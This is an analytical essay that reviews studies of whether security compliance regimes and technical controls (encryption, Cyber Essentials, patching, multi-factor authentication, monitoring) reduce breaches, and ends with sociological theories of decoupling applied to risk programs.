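*When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), a much larger study, followed US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. Its data covered 938 breaches and, by the final year, 5,882 hospitals. The study counted the security technologies each hospital ran, up to ten, such as encryption, intrusion detection and single sign-on, and averaged the count over the years.

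Hospitals with more technology had more breaches, the reverse of what the researchers expected. Each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach in 2005 (a coefficient of 0.34 on the log-odds scale). The association grew slightly over time, but the increase was only marginally significant. The researchers tried to rule out reverse causation by relating one year's technology to the next year's breaches, and one year's breaches to the next year's technology. The results barely changed.

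The researchers attribute this to the data mixing two kinds of hospital: "substantive" adopters, which build security into their daily work, and "symbolic" adopters, which install it mainly for appearances. They conclude that symbolic adoption makes security investments less effective and leads to more breaches.

This finding would be important for anyone who runs a compliance program, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody observed how the hospitals used their technology. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two classes by how their risk of a breach changed over the nine years. Angst and colleagues then looked at which traits went with the class whose risk rose faster. Those hospitals tended to be older, smaller, for-profit and faith-based, to belong to smaller hospital groups, and to be slower to adopt new technology. The theory had predicted all of these traits, but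 it had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, and they turned out to be the opposite.

The "symbolic" hospitals have more breaches partly because the model used breaches to define the class. The label is based on the hospitals' traits, which may have other explanations. An old, small hospital may have weak security because its computers are obsolete and its IT department has two people, even if everyone there takes security seriously.

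The coefficients don't fit this explanation very well either. The table shows them as the change in the odds of a breach associated with one more security technology. The 2013 figures are approximate because they extend the yearly trend in a straight line.

| Class | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 46 percent higher | About 70 percent higher |
| Symbolic | 11 percent lower (not statistically significant) | About 40 percent higher |

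Among substantive adopters, more security technology was associated with more breaches at both the start and the end of the study period, the opposite of what we would expect if the technology worked only for them. The trend was significantly upward only among symbolic adopters. Angst and colleagues concede that substantive adopters' performance did not improve and describe the benefit as avoiding a loss.

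The symbolic class also seems to be very small. For hospitals with an average amount of technology, the model estimates that a symbolic hospital's chance of a breach was 0.3 percentage points higher than a substantive one's in 2005, 5.7 points higher in 2008 and 37.8 points higher in 2013. But only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals, about 2 percent, had a breach in 2013. If the model's predicted total is close to that number, at most about one hospital in eighteen can be in the symbolic class. The study may therefore have identified a few hundred hospitals with a bad run of breaches rather than two types of American hospital.

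The breach count is also a problem because Angst and colleagues assumed that a breach at a hospital group affected every hospital in it, so one incident at a group of 50 hospitals counts as 50. They found 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson found 234 in the same databases. Their yearly totals were 9 in 2005, 202 in 2006 and 37 in 2007, which would be odd if the breaches were independent. For-profit status raised the odds of being in the symbolic class about 80-fold, and a few breaches at for-profit chains late in the period could produce an effect that large.

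Only the first result holds up. Hospitals with more security products did not have fewer reported breaches, though they may have had fewer breaches in total. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one breach in ten becomes known, and hospitals with more security technology may detect more of theirs.

### Encryption and publicized data loss

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, and many rules encourage it. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, examined whether hospitals that adopted encryption had fewer publicized losses of patient data. Their data covered 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008, when about 1.9 percent of hospitals had such a loss each year.

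Hospitals with encryption software had an annual breach rate 0.4 percentage points higher than hospitals without it, after adjustment for size, finances and other software (95 percent interval 0.14 to 0.65). The increase came from lost equipment and insider fraud, with no clear change in thefts.

Hospitals with more data to lose may also be more likely to encrypt it, so Miller and Tucker used differences in state law as an instrument for encryption. Many states had passed laws requiring organizations to tell customers about breaches, and some of these laws made a blanket exception for encrypted data, which gave hospitals an extra legal reason to buy encryption. After the laws passed, adoption rose from 38 to 52 percent in states with a blanket exception and from 50 to 54 percent in states whose laws had none. With this instrument, the estimated effect of encryption grew to 1.5 points (interval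 1.0 to 1.9).

Against a base of 1.9 percent, that effect would mean encryption more than doubled a hospital's chance of a publicized loss. Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals that encrypt because of a legal exception may do it less thoroughly than hospitals that want to protect their data. They also suspect that staff take less care of a laptop when they believe its contents are safe, but had no data on staff behavior. Another possible explanation is that the new laws drew attention to breaches. The estimate stayed at 1.2 points when losses revealed by official state records were excluded, but reporters may also have been paying more attention.

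The bigger limitation is that the study measures publicized data losses rather than the harm they cause. If a nurse leaves an encrypted laptop on a train, that can count as a publicized loss even if nobody can ever read the files. Encryption could therefore have prevented a lot of identity theft while publicized losses went up. Miller and Tucker think it very likely that encryption limits the harm from stolen data.

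Encryption doesn't always protect data, as an example from one study of hospitals shows. In August 2006, someone stole a laptop with the details of 28,400 patients of a Michigan hospital from a nurse's car. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. The hospital could still have answered yes to the survey question the study relied on, which asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how widely or how well.

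### The Israeli directive

The best evidence that controls reduce incidents comes from the same Israeli survey in which firms with more controls reported more attacks. The law required firms to respond, and 81 percent of the 2,500 that received the survey did. It asked about 20 controls, and the 993 firms in the analysis used an average of 15 of them.

Gandal and colleagues needed an instrument that had led some firms to adopt controls before the period in which the survey counted incidents. They used whether a firm said it had fully implemented the security guidance that the Israeli National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017. The guidance was more than 140 pages long. All 993 firms knew about it, and 384 said they had implemented it fully.

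Firms that had implemented the guidance averaged 15.8 controls, and 42 percent of them had dealt with an attack in the past year. The other firms averaged 14.7 controls, and 49 percent had dealt with an attack. Dividing the 7-point difference in incidents by the difference of 1.1 controls gives about 6 percentage points per control. Adjusting for size, industry, use of cloud services and other factors lowers the estimate to 4.7 points.

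Gandal and colleagues also looked at six basic controls:

- a strong password policy;
- up-to-date software;
- two-factor authentication;
- malware detection;
- systems that the manufacturer still supports;
- encryption.

For large, high-revenue firms that sell online and use cloud services, adopting all six cuts the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent.

These estimates are large but imprecise. The p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the result was significant in a one-sided test. The standard error for the six basic controls implies a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5.

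The instrument's validity matters more than the estimate's precision. Gandal and colleagues interpret "we implemented the guidance" as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and they assume, implausibly, that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading firms to adopt more of the listed controls. A vigilant firm probably also configures its firewall properly, closes old accounts and reads its alerts, none of which adds to the count of controls. If so, the method attributes the results of all that work to 1.1 extra controls.

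A comparison in the paper is consistent with this. Among firms that had all six basic controls, 47 percent of those that had implemented the guidance reported an incident, against 65 percent of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since firms that followed the guidance probably installed the controls earlier and the others may have installed them after an attack. But the gap could also arise because vigilant firms operate the same controls better. The researchers argue that their estimate is, if anything, too small, because some firms will have implemented the guidance in response to an incident. That bias is real, but vigilance biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

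The survey also asked whether a firm "had to handle" an attack, which includes failed attempts. About 10 percent of the firms that had handled one reported any harm, too few for Gandal and colleagues to study losses. The raw difference between 49 and 42 percent may be the most useful number for a manager who wants to know how much following official guidance helps. It is modest, and some of it probably reflects the kind of firm that follows guidance.

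### Cyber Essentials and the 98.5 percent figure

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, is unusual because it certifies a short list of technical controls. A certified organization must have firewalls, secure configuration, control over user accounts, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, the organization assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test a sample of the organization's systems. Both certificates last a year.

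Supporters of the scheme sometimes say that its controls mitigate 98.5 or 99 percent of vulnerabilities. The first figure comes from *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues. They randomly selected 200 software vulnerabilities from about 10,500 added to a public database over two years, then studied four small British firms (a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business) through interviews and network reviews. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would deal with each one.

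They judged that the controls would fully mitigate 95 of the 137 vulnerabilities (69.3 percent), partly mitigate 40 (29.2 percent) and not mitigate 2 (1.5 percent). The 98.5 percent includes both full and partial mitigation. For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities, the firm could still be exposed until the software's maker released a fix and the firm installed it.

Such and colleagues say the 98.5 percent figure is a judgment about what would happen if a firm implemented all the controls almost perfectly. No one tested it by attacking the firms with and without the controls. The study also left out phishing, dishonest insiders and attackers who target a particular firm. Closing 98.5 percent of vulnerabilities does not mean stopping 98.5 percent of attacks, because attackers use some vulnerabilities constantly and others never, and a single open one may be enough.

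Later citations of the figure have been less careful. *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024), which the British government commissioned, says a 2015 report by the same research group showed that the controls mitigated 99 percent of 200 vulnerabilities. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) says the same report found that the controls completely mitigated 131, or about 66 percent. Presumably the 99 percent again includes partial mitigations.

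Badva and colleagues instead studied real breaches, using a security company's reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that had to happen for the attack to succeed, and marked where a control could have stopped it. They concluded that the five controls could stop most attacks at the first stage. Once an attacker was inside, organizations often also needed other measures, including backups, logging and monitoring.

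This is better evidence than a list of vulnerabilities, since criminals had used these methods. But it is still a judgment made in hindsight, and it assumes the controls work. A collection of breaches also can't show how often organizations with the controls get breached, because it leaves out the organizations that weren't breached.

### The government's evaluation and the insurance claims

Pye Tait Consulting did not measure successful attacks because, it explained, they may be infrequent and organizations may not disclose them. It relied mainly on surveys of 606 organizations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. In the first group, 82 percent were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats.

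Confidence is weak evidence here, because organizations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their security as those that had. The evaluation suggests overconfidence as a possible explanation. It did not match the two groups on other characteristics, and certification bodies passed the survey on to their customers, so organizations pleased with the scheme may have been more likely to answer.

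Its most informative question was whether organizations would have put the controls in place without the scheme. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answers ranged from 8.4 (for secure configuration, user access and updates) to 9.2 (for firewalls). If these answers are right, the certificate changed little for most holders, however good the controls are. But the answers may be too high, since people like to think they would have done the sensible thing anyway. One large company told the interviewers that the scheme made it aware of 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life.

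The strongest claims for Cyber Essentials rest on insurance data. Pye Tait Consulting cites a figure from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency behind the scheme, that certified organizations made 80 percent fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organizations with the same policy. The NCSC later reported that certified organizations were 92 percent less likely to make a claim. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister told an audience that "we can now prove" the scheme works.

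The data don't prove that certification reduces breaches. They came from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. According to *Cyber Liability Insurance*, from IASME, the company that delivers the scheme, this insurance covers up to £25,000 and is available to organizations that certify their entire operation, have a turnover under £20 million, are based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, and opt in. Organizations that certify everything were probably more careful than average to begin with.

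The two groups may also differ in how readily they claim. A company that pays for cyber insurance presumably worries about an attack and knows it has a policy. One that got free cover by ticking a box might forget about it, or not bother to claim for a small loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that certification halves incidents, from 4 to 2 per 100 organizations a year. If organizations with free cover claim for one incident in five and those that paid claim for every one, the first group will make 0.4 claims per 100 organizations and the second will make 4, a difference of 90 percent rather than 50.

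The controls are sensible, and a gap as large as 80 or 92 percent would be surprising if they had no effect. But the gap is not a reliable estimate of how many breaches certification prevents. Estimating that would require comparing similar organizations before and after certification, with incidents counted the same way in both groups.

National statistics don't reveal much about whether the scheme works either. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that cyberattacks in Britain were at record highs when the government celebrated the scheme's tenth anniversary. Just over 31,000 organizations then held a certificate, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible, so even a perfect scheme would hardly have changed the national total.

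Some certified organizations have had serious breaches. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis from the University of Strathclyde, investigated how this happened, using a survey of large organizations, a review of every question and test in the scheme, and an interview with a former assessor. It concluded that neither level of the certificate could serve as an independent measure of assurance and that both had problems in large organizations. The scheme could still prevent many breaches even if a few certified companies suffer them. But the basic certificate is a self-assessment, which matters to buyers who accept it instead of checking a supplier's security.

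### ISO 27001 and PCI DSS

There is even less evidence on two better-known standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organization manages information security, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard for organizations that handle card data.

In their review of earlier research, Gandal and colleagues mention two studies of ISO 27001 and none of PCI DSS. Neither ISO 27001 study measured breaches as an outcome. Toftegaard (2022) found that certification had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that companies' share prices did worse than expected around the time the companies became compliant, which reflects investors' reactions more than security.

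ISO 27001 certification doesn't guarantee that basic controls are in place either. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organizations with ISO 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials, and 42 percent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result is not surprising because ISO 27001 certification, like ISO/IEC 42001 certification, covers procedures.

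Better outcome studies of either standard would need to avoid judging compliance in hindsight, a mistake that is especially tempting with PCI DSS. After a breach, investigators know how the attacker got in, so they can usually find a requirement that the company had failed to meet. If they then record the company as noncompliant, compliant companies will appear never to have breaches. A fair test would use each company's compliance status from before the breach and look just as hard for unmet requirements at companies that had no breach.

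## Which technical security controls go with fewer breaches

A certificate such as Cyber Essentials covers several controls at once, so a manager couldn't learn which one to pay for first from even a good study of certified firms. Choosing between them requires data on individual controls, much of which belongs to insurers and insurance brokers. They ask firms about security when arranging a policy, or scan the firms' networks from outside, and later learn which firms had an incident.

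*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews studies that relate security controls to incidents. To qualify, a study had to cover real systems facing real attackers and use an outcome that matters to the whole organization, such as an insurance claim, rather than one like the number of viruses a program detects. Eighteen studies qualified, seven by academics and eleven from industry.

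The studies contained 128 variables, each with a number relating it to incidents. Woods and Seymour couldn't average these numbers, because one study counted claims, another counted infected computers and a third measured the cost of a breach. Instead they grouped similar variables and looked for groups that repeatedly ranked near the top. The resulting ranking is rough and can't be used to estimate how many breaches any control prevents. Reducing the attack surface came first and fast patching second.

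### How five controls stop or limit an attack

An organization's attack surface is everything an outsider can reach and try to break into, such as login pages, open network ports and forgotten servers. Administrators reduce it through hardening, which means closing unused ports, disabling default accounts and applying secure settings to every machine, so an attacker who scans the network finds fewer ways in. But part of the attack surface comes from an organization's size. One study in the review found that the number of addresses and domains a web-hosting company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent.

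Patching closes software flaws that attackers already know about. Speed matters because attackers can also use a new patch to find the flaw it fixes. Coalition, a cyber insurer, found in 2023 that policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to file a claim. The odds of a claim were 3.69 times as high for policyholders running software that its maker no longer patched.

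Privileged access management limits who has administrator rights. It stops an attacker who has taken over an ordinary employee's account from using it to install software or switch off the antivirus program, but it doesn't keep attackers out. It is a form of least privilege, which means giving people and programs only the access their tasks need.

Monitoring also works mainly after a break-in. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches laptops and servers for suspicious behavior and can block it. Many firms also have a security operations center, a team that reviews the alerts. The aim is to remove attackers before they copy or encrypt anything important.

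Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in.

### The 2023 ranking

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the broker Marsh McLennan, has the most detailed ranking of these controls. Marsh McLennan matched its clients' security questionnaires with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the incident rate of firms that answered no by the rate of firms that answered yes. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control had incidents twice as often.

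| Control | What firms said yes to | Ratio | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Tools enforce secure settings and reapply them | 5.58 | 96% |
| Privileged access | Software manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Endpoint monitoring | "Advanced endpoint security" | 2.23 | 82% |
| Logging and monitoring | A security operations center with basic alerting | 2.19 | 88% |
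| Patching, high-severity flaws | A target of seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Training | Phishing campaigns on own staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Patching, critical flaws | A target of seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Email filtering | Attachments tested in isolation before delivery | 1.56 | 75% |
| Multi-factor authentication | Required for remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data | 1.44 | Not given |

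Training ranks above multi-factor authentication here, but the training figure is based only on whether a firm sends its own staff fake phishing emails at least once a year. If the ratio of 1.76 were the effect of those emails, they would prevent 43 percent of incidents. But in the San Diego trial, training after a fake email lowered the odds of clicking on the next one by less than 10 percent.

A more likely explanation is that the 11 percent of firms that don't send fake phishing emails neglect other things too. Suppose the emails have no effect, and that each year 8 percent of 900 well-run firms and 20 percent of 100 badly run ones have an incident. If 855 of the well-run firms and 45 of the badly run ones send the emails, the firms that send them will have an incident rate of 8.6 percent. The rate for the others will be 14.6 percent, or 1.7 times as high.

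Marsh McLennan looked at each control on its own, without adjusting for a firm's size, industry or other controls. The comparison can help an insurer predict which firms will file claims, but it doesn't show how much a firm would reduce its own risk by adding a control. Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying the ratios because the controls overlap. Multiplying just the top three would give the absurd result that a firm with all of them is 36 times safer.

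Another weakness of the hardening figure is that only 4 percent of firms lacked the control. With an overall incident rate of 9.6 percent, a ratio of 5.58 implies that about 45 percent of those firms had an incident, against 8 percent of the rest. Marsh McLennan doesn't give the number of firms or a margin of error. If there were 500 firms, 20 lacked hardening and about nine of those had an incident. Four fewer incidents among them would cut the ratio to about 3.

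The patching figures are also odd, because fast patching of high-severity flaws has a higher ratio than fast patching of critical flaws, which are more dangerous. Fixing the most dangerous flaws should matter most, so the higher ratio probably reflects the unusual kind of firm that tries to fix even high-severity flaws within a week. The question was also about the firm's target, which it may not meet. Better evidence for patching comes from scanning companies, which check from outside whether a firm's software is up to date. In two studies that matched such scans with claims, patching speed ranked second among the predictors, and in a third it was the strongest technical predictor.

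Hardening and patching still belong near the top of the list, because several studies using different methods support them and each should work for a clear technical reason. The order of the controls further down is much less meaningful, and a difference as small as that between 1.76 and 1.44 shouldn't affect budget decisions.

### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication has the weakest association with claims of any control that Marsh McLennan ranked. But Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), using Microsoft's data in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated that it lowers by 99.22 percent the risk that an attacker takes over a business account.

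Microsoft doesn't hear about every stolen account, since many victims just change their password. The researchers, who all worked for the company, therefore borrowed a method that epidemiologists use when people underreport something. Specialists had examined accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with multi-factor authentication and 15,195 of accounts without it. Meyer and colleagues used random samples of all accounts to estimate what fraction of the true total those cases made up, then scaled up:

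- With multi-factor authentication: about 59,000 takeovers, or 0.0079 percent of accounts.
- Without it: about 7.1 million, or 1.0071 percent.

The confirmed cases alone would give a reduction of about 91 percent. The rest of the reduction comes from scaling those cases by an estimate that specialists had caught about one takeover in 40 among protected accounts but only one in 470 among unprotected ones. Organizations that require a second factor are probably also more careful in other ways.

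A second test in the same paper is more convincing. It covered 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication where an attacker had the right password and tried to use it. The second factor stopped 98.6 percent of these attempts. Without it, most of them would presumably have succeeded. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 percent of cases and Microsoft's authentication app in just under 1 percent.

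By contrast, Marsh McLennan found a ratio of 1.25 for requiring a second factor on remote logins, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for sensitive data. Only firms that did all three reached 1.44. A ratio below 1 means that firms with the control had more incidents. Requiring a second factor is very unlikely to cause attacks, so the two ratios below 1 are a good indication of how much noise and bias the method allows.

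Woods and Seymour suggest that organizations lose some of the protection through patchy rollout. In a hypothetical firm with 500 accounts, assuming Microsoft's rates and independent risks for each account, the chance of at least one takeover in five months is about 4 percent if every account has multi-factor authentication, 25 percent if 25 accounts lack it, 92 percent if half lack it, and over 99 percent if none has it. Covering only half the accounts therefore reduces the risk very little, and missing just 25 makes it more than six times as high as with full coverage. The risk is higher still if attackers look for the unprotected accounts.

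Stronger attackers are another possible explanation. Google researchers (Doerfler and colleagues, 2019) found that login checks on personal accounts stopped every automated attack but only 76 percent of targeted ones. Marsh McLennan may have larger clients, who attract attackers willing to hijack a phone number to get the login code. The advisory board for NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* warned in early 2026 that attackers routinely get past weak forms of multi-factor authentication, especially codes sent by text or email.

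Woods and Seymour also point out that comparing one variable at a time can produce spurious results. They cite a study in which 69 percent of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81 percent of those without. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a firm restore its servers, so the firms that used it probably paid less often because they were better run. But that bias would make multi-factor authentication look more effective than it is, so it can't explain a weak result.

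The two studies' results may be compatible, because they count different things. Multi-factor authentication blocks logins with stolen passwords, but insurance claims also arise from unpatched devices, fraudulent invoices and attacks on suppliers. It could therefore stop nearly all password attacks and still reduce total incidents only moderately. Suppose that 31 percent of incidents at firms without it begin with a stolen password, and that it stops 99 percent of those. Total incidents would fall by about 31 percent, a ratio of 1.44, which is the figure Marsh McLennan found. In Coalition's claims data for 2025, stolen credentials were the way in for 27 percent of ransomware attacks and software flaws for 38 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Those data cover different firms in a different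 year, and many of the firms already used multi-factor authentication, but they suggest that 31 percent is a plausible share.

Other rankings put multi-factor authentication much higher. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from Indiana University's CACR, selects 12 safeguards by counting how often each appeared in three sources with a published method, one of them from Microsoft. Three of the 12 are forms of multi-factor authentication, and patching isn't on the list. This is a count of recommendations, so it doesn't refute the claims data, but a firm's spending would differ considerably depending on which ranking it followed.

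### Response exercises in the 2025 study

Marsh McLennan repeated its study in 2025 with thousands of organizations. Surprisingly, firms that regularly ran incident-response exercises, in which managers rehearse what they would do after a break-in, were 13 percent less likely to have a material cyber event, according to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). That release ranks response planning, which includes these exercises, fifth, behind hardening, EDR, monitoring, and training with phishing tests. The version Marsh McLennan sent to a newswire omits hardening and ranks response planning fourth. *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), in the trade magazine Risk & Insurance, ranks it first.

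Rehearsing incident response can't directly stop a break-in. It might keep a small intrusion from becoming a material event, and it might expose weaknesses that the firm then fixes, which is the explanation Marsh, the broker, prefers. A Marsh executive said in the release that the research "confirms" such secondary benefits, but Computer Weekly's *Incident response planning cuts the risk of claiming on cyber security insurance* reports Marsh's position as possible, though not proven. Alternatively, as with the phishing campaigns, firms that hold exercises may simply be well run. The 13 percent difference is small enough that this could explain all of it.

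Computer Weekly also cautions against comparing the 2025 results directly with those of 2023. The share of firms with a target for patching high-severity flaws supposedly rose from 24 to 89 percent in two years, and the share with a target for critical flaws from 53 to 89 percent. Some of the increase may come from a change in the question, since the 2023 figures counted only firms with a target of seven days or less. The use of software to manage administrator rights, second in the 2023 ranking, fell from 35 to 27 percent.

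### Having a control and running it well

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has it. Their two strongest predictors, patching speed and attack surface size, fit this conclusion. Nearly every firm patches its software eventually, so firms differ in how fast they do it, and an attack surface stays small only if someone keeps closing off points of exposure.

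In one study of ransomware victims covered by the review, firms with backups were no less likely to pay the ransom than firms without. Firms that could recover their systems paid in 65 percent of cases, and those that couldn't paid in 84 percent. The review notes that this result is close to a tautology, but it's useful because a backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete, or the attacker may have encrypted it too.

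Newer claims data support the same conclusion about monitoring. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) describes the Akira group, which accounted for more than 40 percent of the insurer's ransomware claims in 2025. Sixty percent of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. The only victims that avoided full encryption had both such a product and people watching its alerts around the clock. At some of the other firms, the software had presumably raised alarms at night, when nobody was there to act on them.

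EDR may still reduce risk despite the 60 percent figure. If 80 percent of At-Bay's customers had EDR, firms with it would be underrepresented among the victims, and their risk would be 62 percent lower than that of firms without it. At-Bay doesn't report the actual share. The insurer also sells security services, so it has some interest in concluding that firms need round-the-clock monitoring.

The 2025 Marsh McLennan study has similar findings. Each additional 25 percent of computers covered by EDR went with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach, and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication went with a 9 percent lower likelihood than other kinds. The quality and realism of training mattered more than the number of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025).

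However, comparing firms by how well they run a control has the same problem as comparing them by whether they have it, and the problem may be worse, because a firm that gets EDR onto every laptop is likely to be good at everything else too. Better implementation also didn't consistently go with a higher ratio in the 2023 figures. A security operations center with round-the-clock staff and active threat intelligence had a ratio of 1.56, while one with basic alerting had 2.19. Implementation still very plausibly matters, because there are obvious mechanisms, such as the 25 accounts without a second factor, but the claims data can't show how much of the difference it explains.

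### What insurers can see

Woods and Seymour both have ties to the industry that produced much of their review's evidence. The review lists Woods's affiliations as the University of Edinburgh and Coalition, and Seymour's as Coalition. One of the 18 studies is Coalition's own. Three more involve Marsh, and two of these cover overlapping periods, so some of the agreement between studies may come from the same claims.

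The review acknowledges the risk of bias in industry data. It argues that the results are reassuring because they favor tasks an IT team can do with public guidance over products vendors can sell. That is a reasonable defense, at least against the suspicion that the review is an advertisement.

A subtler bias comes from what is easy to measure. Many of the studies rely on outside scans of networks, which reveal open ports and outdated software but not who has administrator rights or whether anyone reads the alerts. Woods and Seymour call this the searchlight effect. Attack surface and patching might rank first partly because researchers can measure them well, while only a few questionnaires cover privileged access and monitoring. But attackers start from the same outside view. In Coalition's 2025 data, firms with a virtual private network (VPN) login page open to the internet were three to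 four times as likely to have an incident, and those with exposed remote desktop software were three to eight times as likely.

Unless Coalition compared firms of similar size, firm size explains part of the difference it found. Large firms are more likely to have remote access of every kind, and at At-Bay, firms with revenue of $100 million to $500 million claimed almost seven times as often as firms below $25 million. But many attackers do get in through remote access, which was the entry point for 87 percent of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. Email wasn't the entry point for any of those claims, but it led to 52 percent of all cyber claims, largely through payment fraud, so a firm worried about fraud would have different priorities from one worried about ransomware.

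### Mandates or shared information

Woods and Seymour think that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, since a firm can install a control badly and still comply. Their main example is a rule to patch every flaw within a fixed number of days. Attackers never exploit about 95 percent of the flaws that researchers discover, so firms would spend most of their effort on the wrong ones. Limiting the rule to severe flaws would help less than expected, because the usual severity score poorly predicts which flaws attackers will use.

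Woods and Seymour would rather have governments supply information. The United States already funds a national database of vulnerabilities, a center that helps software makers respond to them, and a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. An administrator with 300 patches waiting can check the catalog and start with the dozen that fix flaws listed there. Woods and Seymour suggest a similar resource for hardening, run by an institution that tracks which configurations go with the most break-ins.

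The case for information is sensible, but the evidence doesn't fully support the case against mandates. The review compared controls rather than laws, so it doesn't show how mandates affect firms. Insurers have in effect imposed their own mandate by refusing to cover firms without certain controls. Multi-factor authentication is now nearly universal among Marsh McLennan's clients, but nobody has shown how many incidents this prevented. Coalition says in *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) that more tools and spending aren't making businesses safer, because incidents are twice as likely as they were five years ago. But attackers have also changed in that time, and incidents might have risen even more without the tools.

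Governments could also combine the two approaches by passing a law that requires firms to fix the flaws in the exploited-vulnerabilities catalog by a deadline. This would avoid most of the wasted effort, and regulators could check much of the result by scanning firms' systems from outside instead of asking for a copy of the patching policy.

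## How risk programs come to produce documents without reducing risk

A firm can write a patching policy that nobody follows, or follow a policy faithfully without becoming any safer. Sociologists have studied both problems since the 1970s, mostly outside technology, and their theories help explain how an organization can produce many documents about risk without reducing the risk much.

### Formal structure and daily work

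Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why modern organizations have so many offices, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that people's work didn't follow them. They argued that organizations adopt such structures partly because society regards them as proper. A company with a safety department looks responsible, which brings it support and helps it avoid claims of negligence, whether or not the department makes anyone safer. Angst and colleagues suspected this kind of symbolic adoption at some hospitals.

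A structure that an organization adopts to win approval often fits its work badly. A mandated curriculum, for instance, may not suit a particular class. Close inspection would expose the misfit, so managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and make inspection a formality. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal structure from daily work "decoupling".

They expected it mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the results, which is true of much AI risk. The bank will learn within a day if its lending assistant is slow, but it may never learn that the assistant led it to refuse someone who would have repaid, because it can't observe repayment on a loan it never made.

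The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied similar ideas to law in 1992. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts that US civil rights law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it. Edelman argued that they first created visible signs of compliance, such as antidiscrimination offices and written rules, and that vague, weakly enforced laws encourage this. The EU's AI Act leaves similar room for interpretation by letting providers choose their own test thresholds.

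In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors can rarely examine much of an organization's work directly, so they tend to check its system for controlling that work, and managers learn to produce records that auditors can check. Power thought an audit could fail either by staying separate from the work and changing nothing, or by leading people to rearrange their work to suit the audit.

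A risk program can produce documents without reducing risk even when no one is dishonest. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that some gaps between policy and practice were deliberate while others were unintended. Punishing dishonest managers would therefore deal with only part of the problem.

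### Policies that people follow without benefit

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had paid too much attention to organizations that ignore their own policies. They thought a gap between means and ends, where people carry out a policy but it does little for the goal, was now more common and more damaging.

Suppose the bank requires a loan officer to review every draft. If officers click "approve" without reading, they are ignoring the policy, and stricter enforcement would help. But suppose they read every word, and the errors come from misread payslips, which nobody can spot without opening the customer's file. Wrong decisions then still go out despite 100 percent compliance, and stricter enforcement would only make officers spend more time on a check that can't catch those errors.

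The annual security course at UC San Diego Health may be a real example of the second case. Most staff completed it on time, but there was no clear sign that it helped.

Organizations are most likely to keep a useless practice when nobody can tell which practices work. *Decoupling revisited* (2012) examines this problem in US nonprofits and finds "symbolic implementation" as well as symbolic adoption. Corporate social responsibility has the same problem, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to study what companies' activities do for society and the environment, not only whether companies carry them out. AI risk programs are newer, and their managers have even less evidence about what works.

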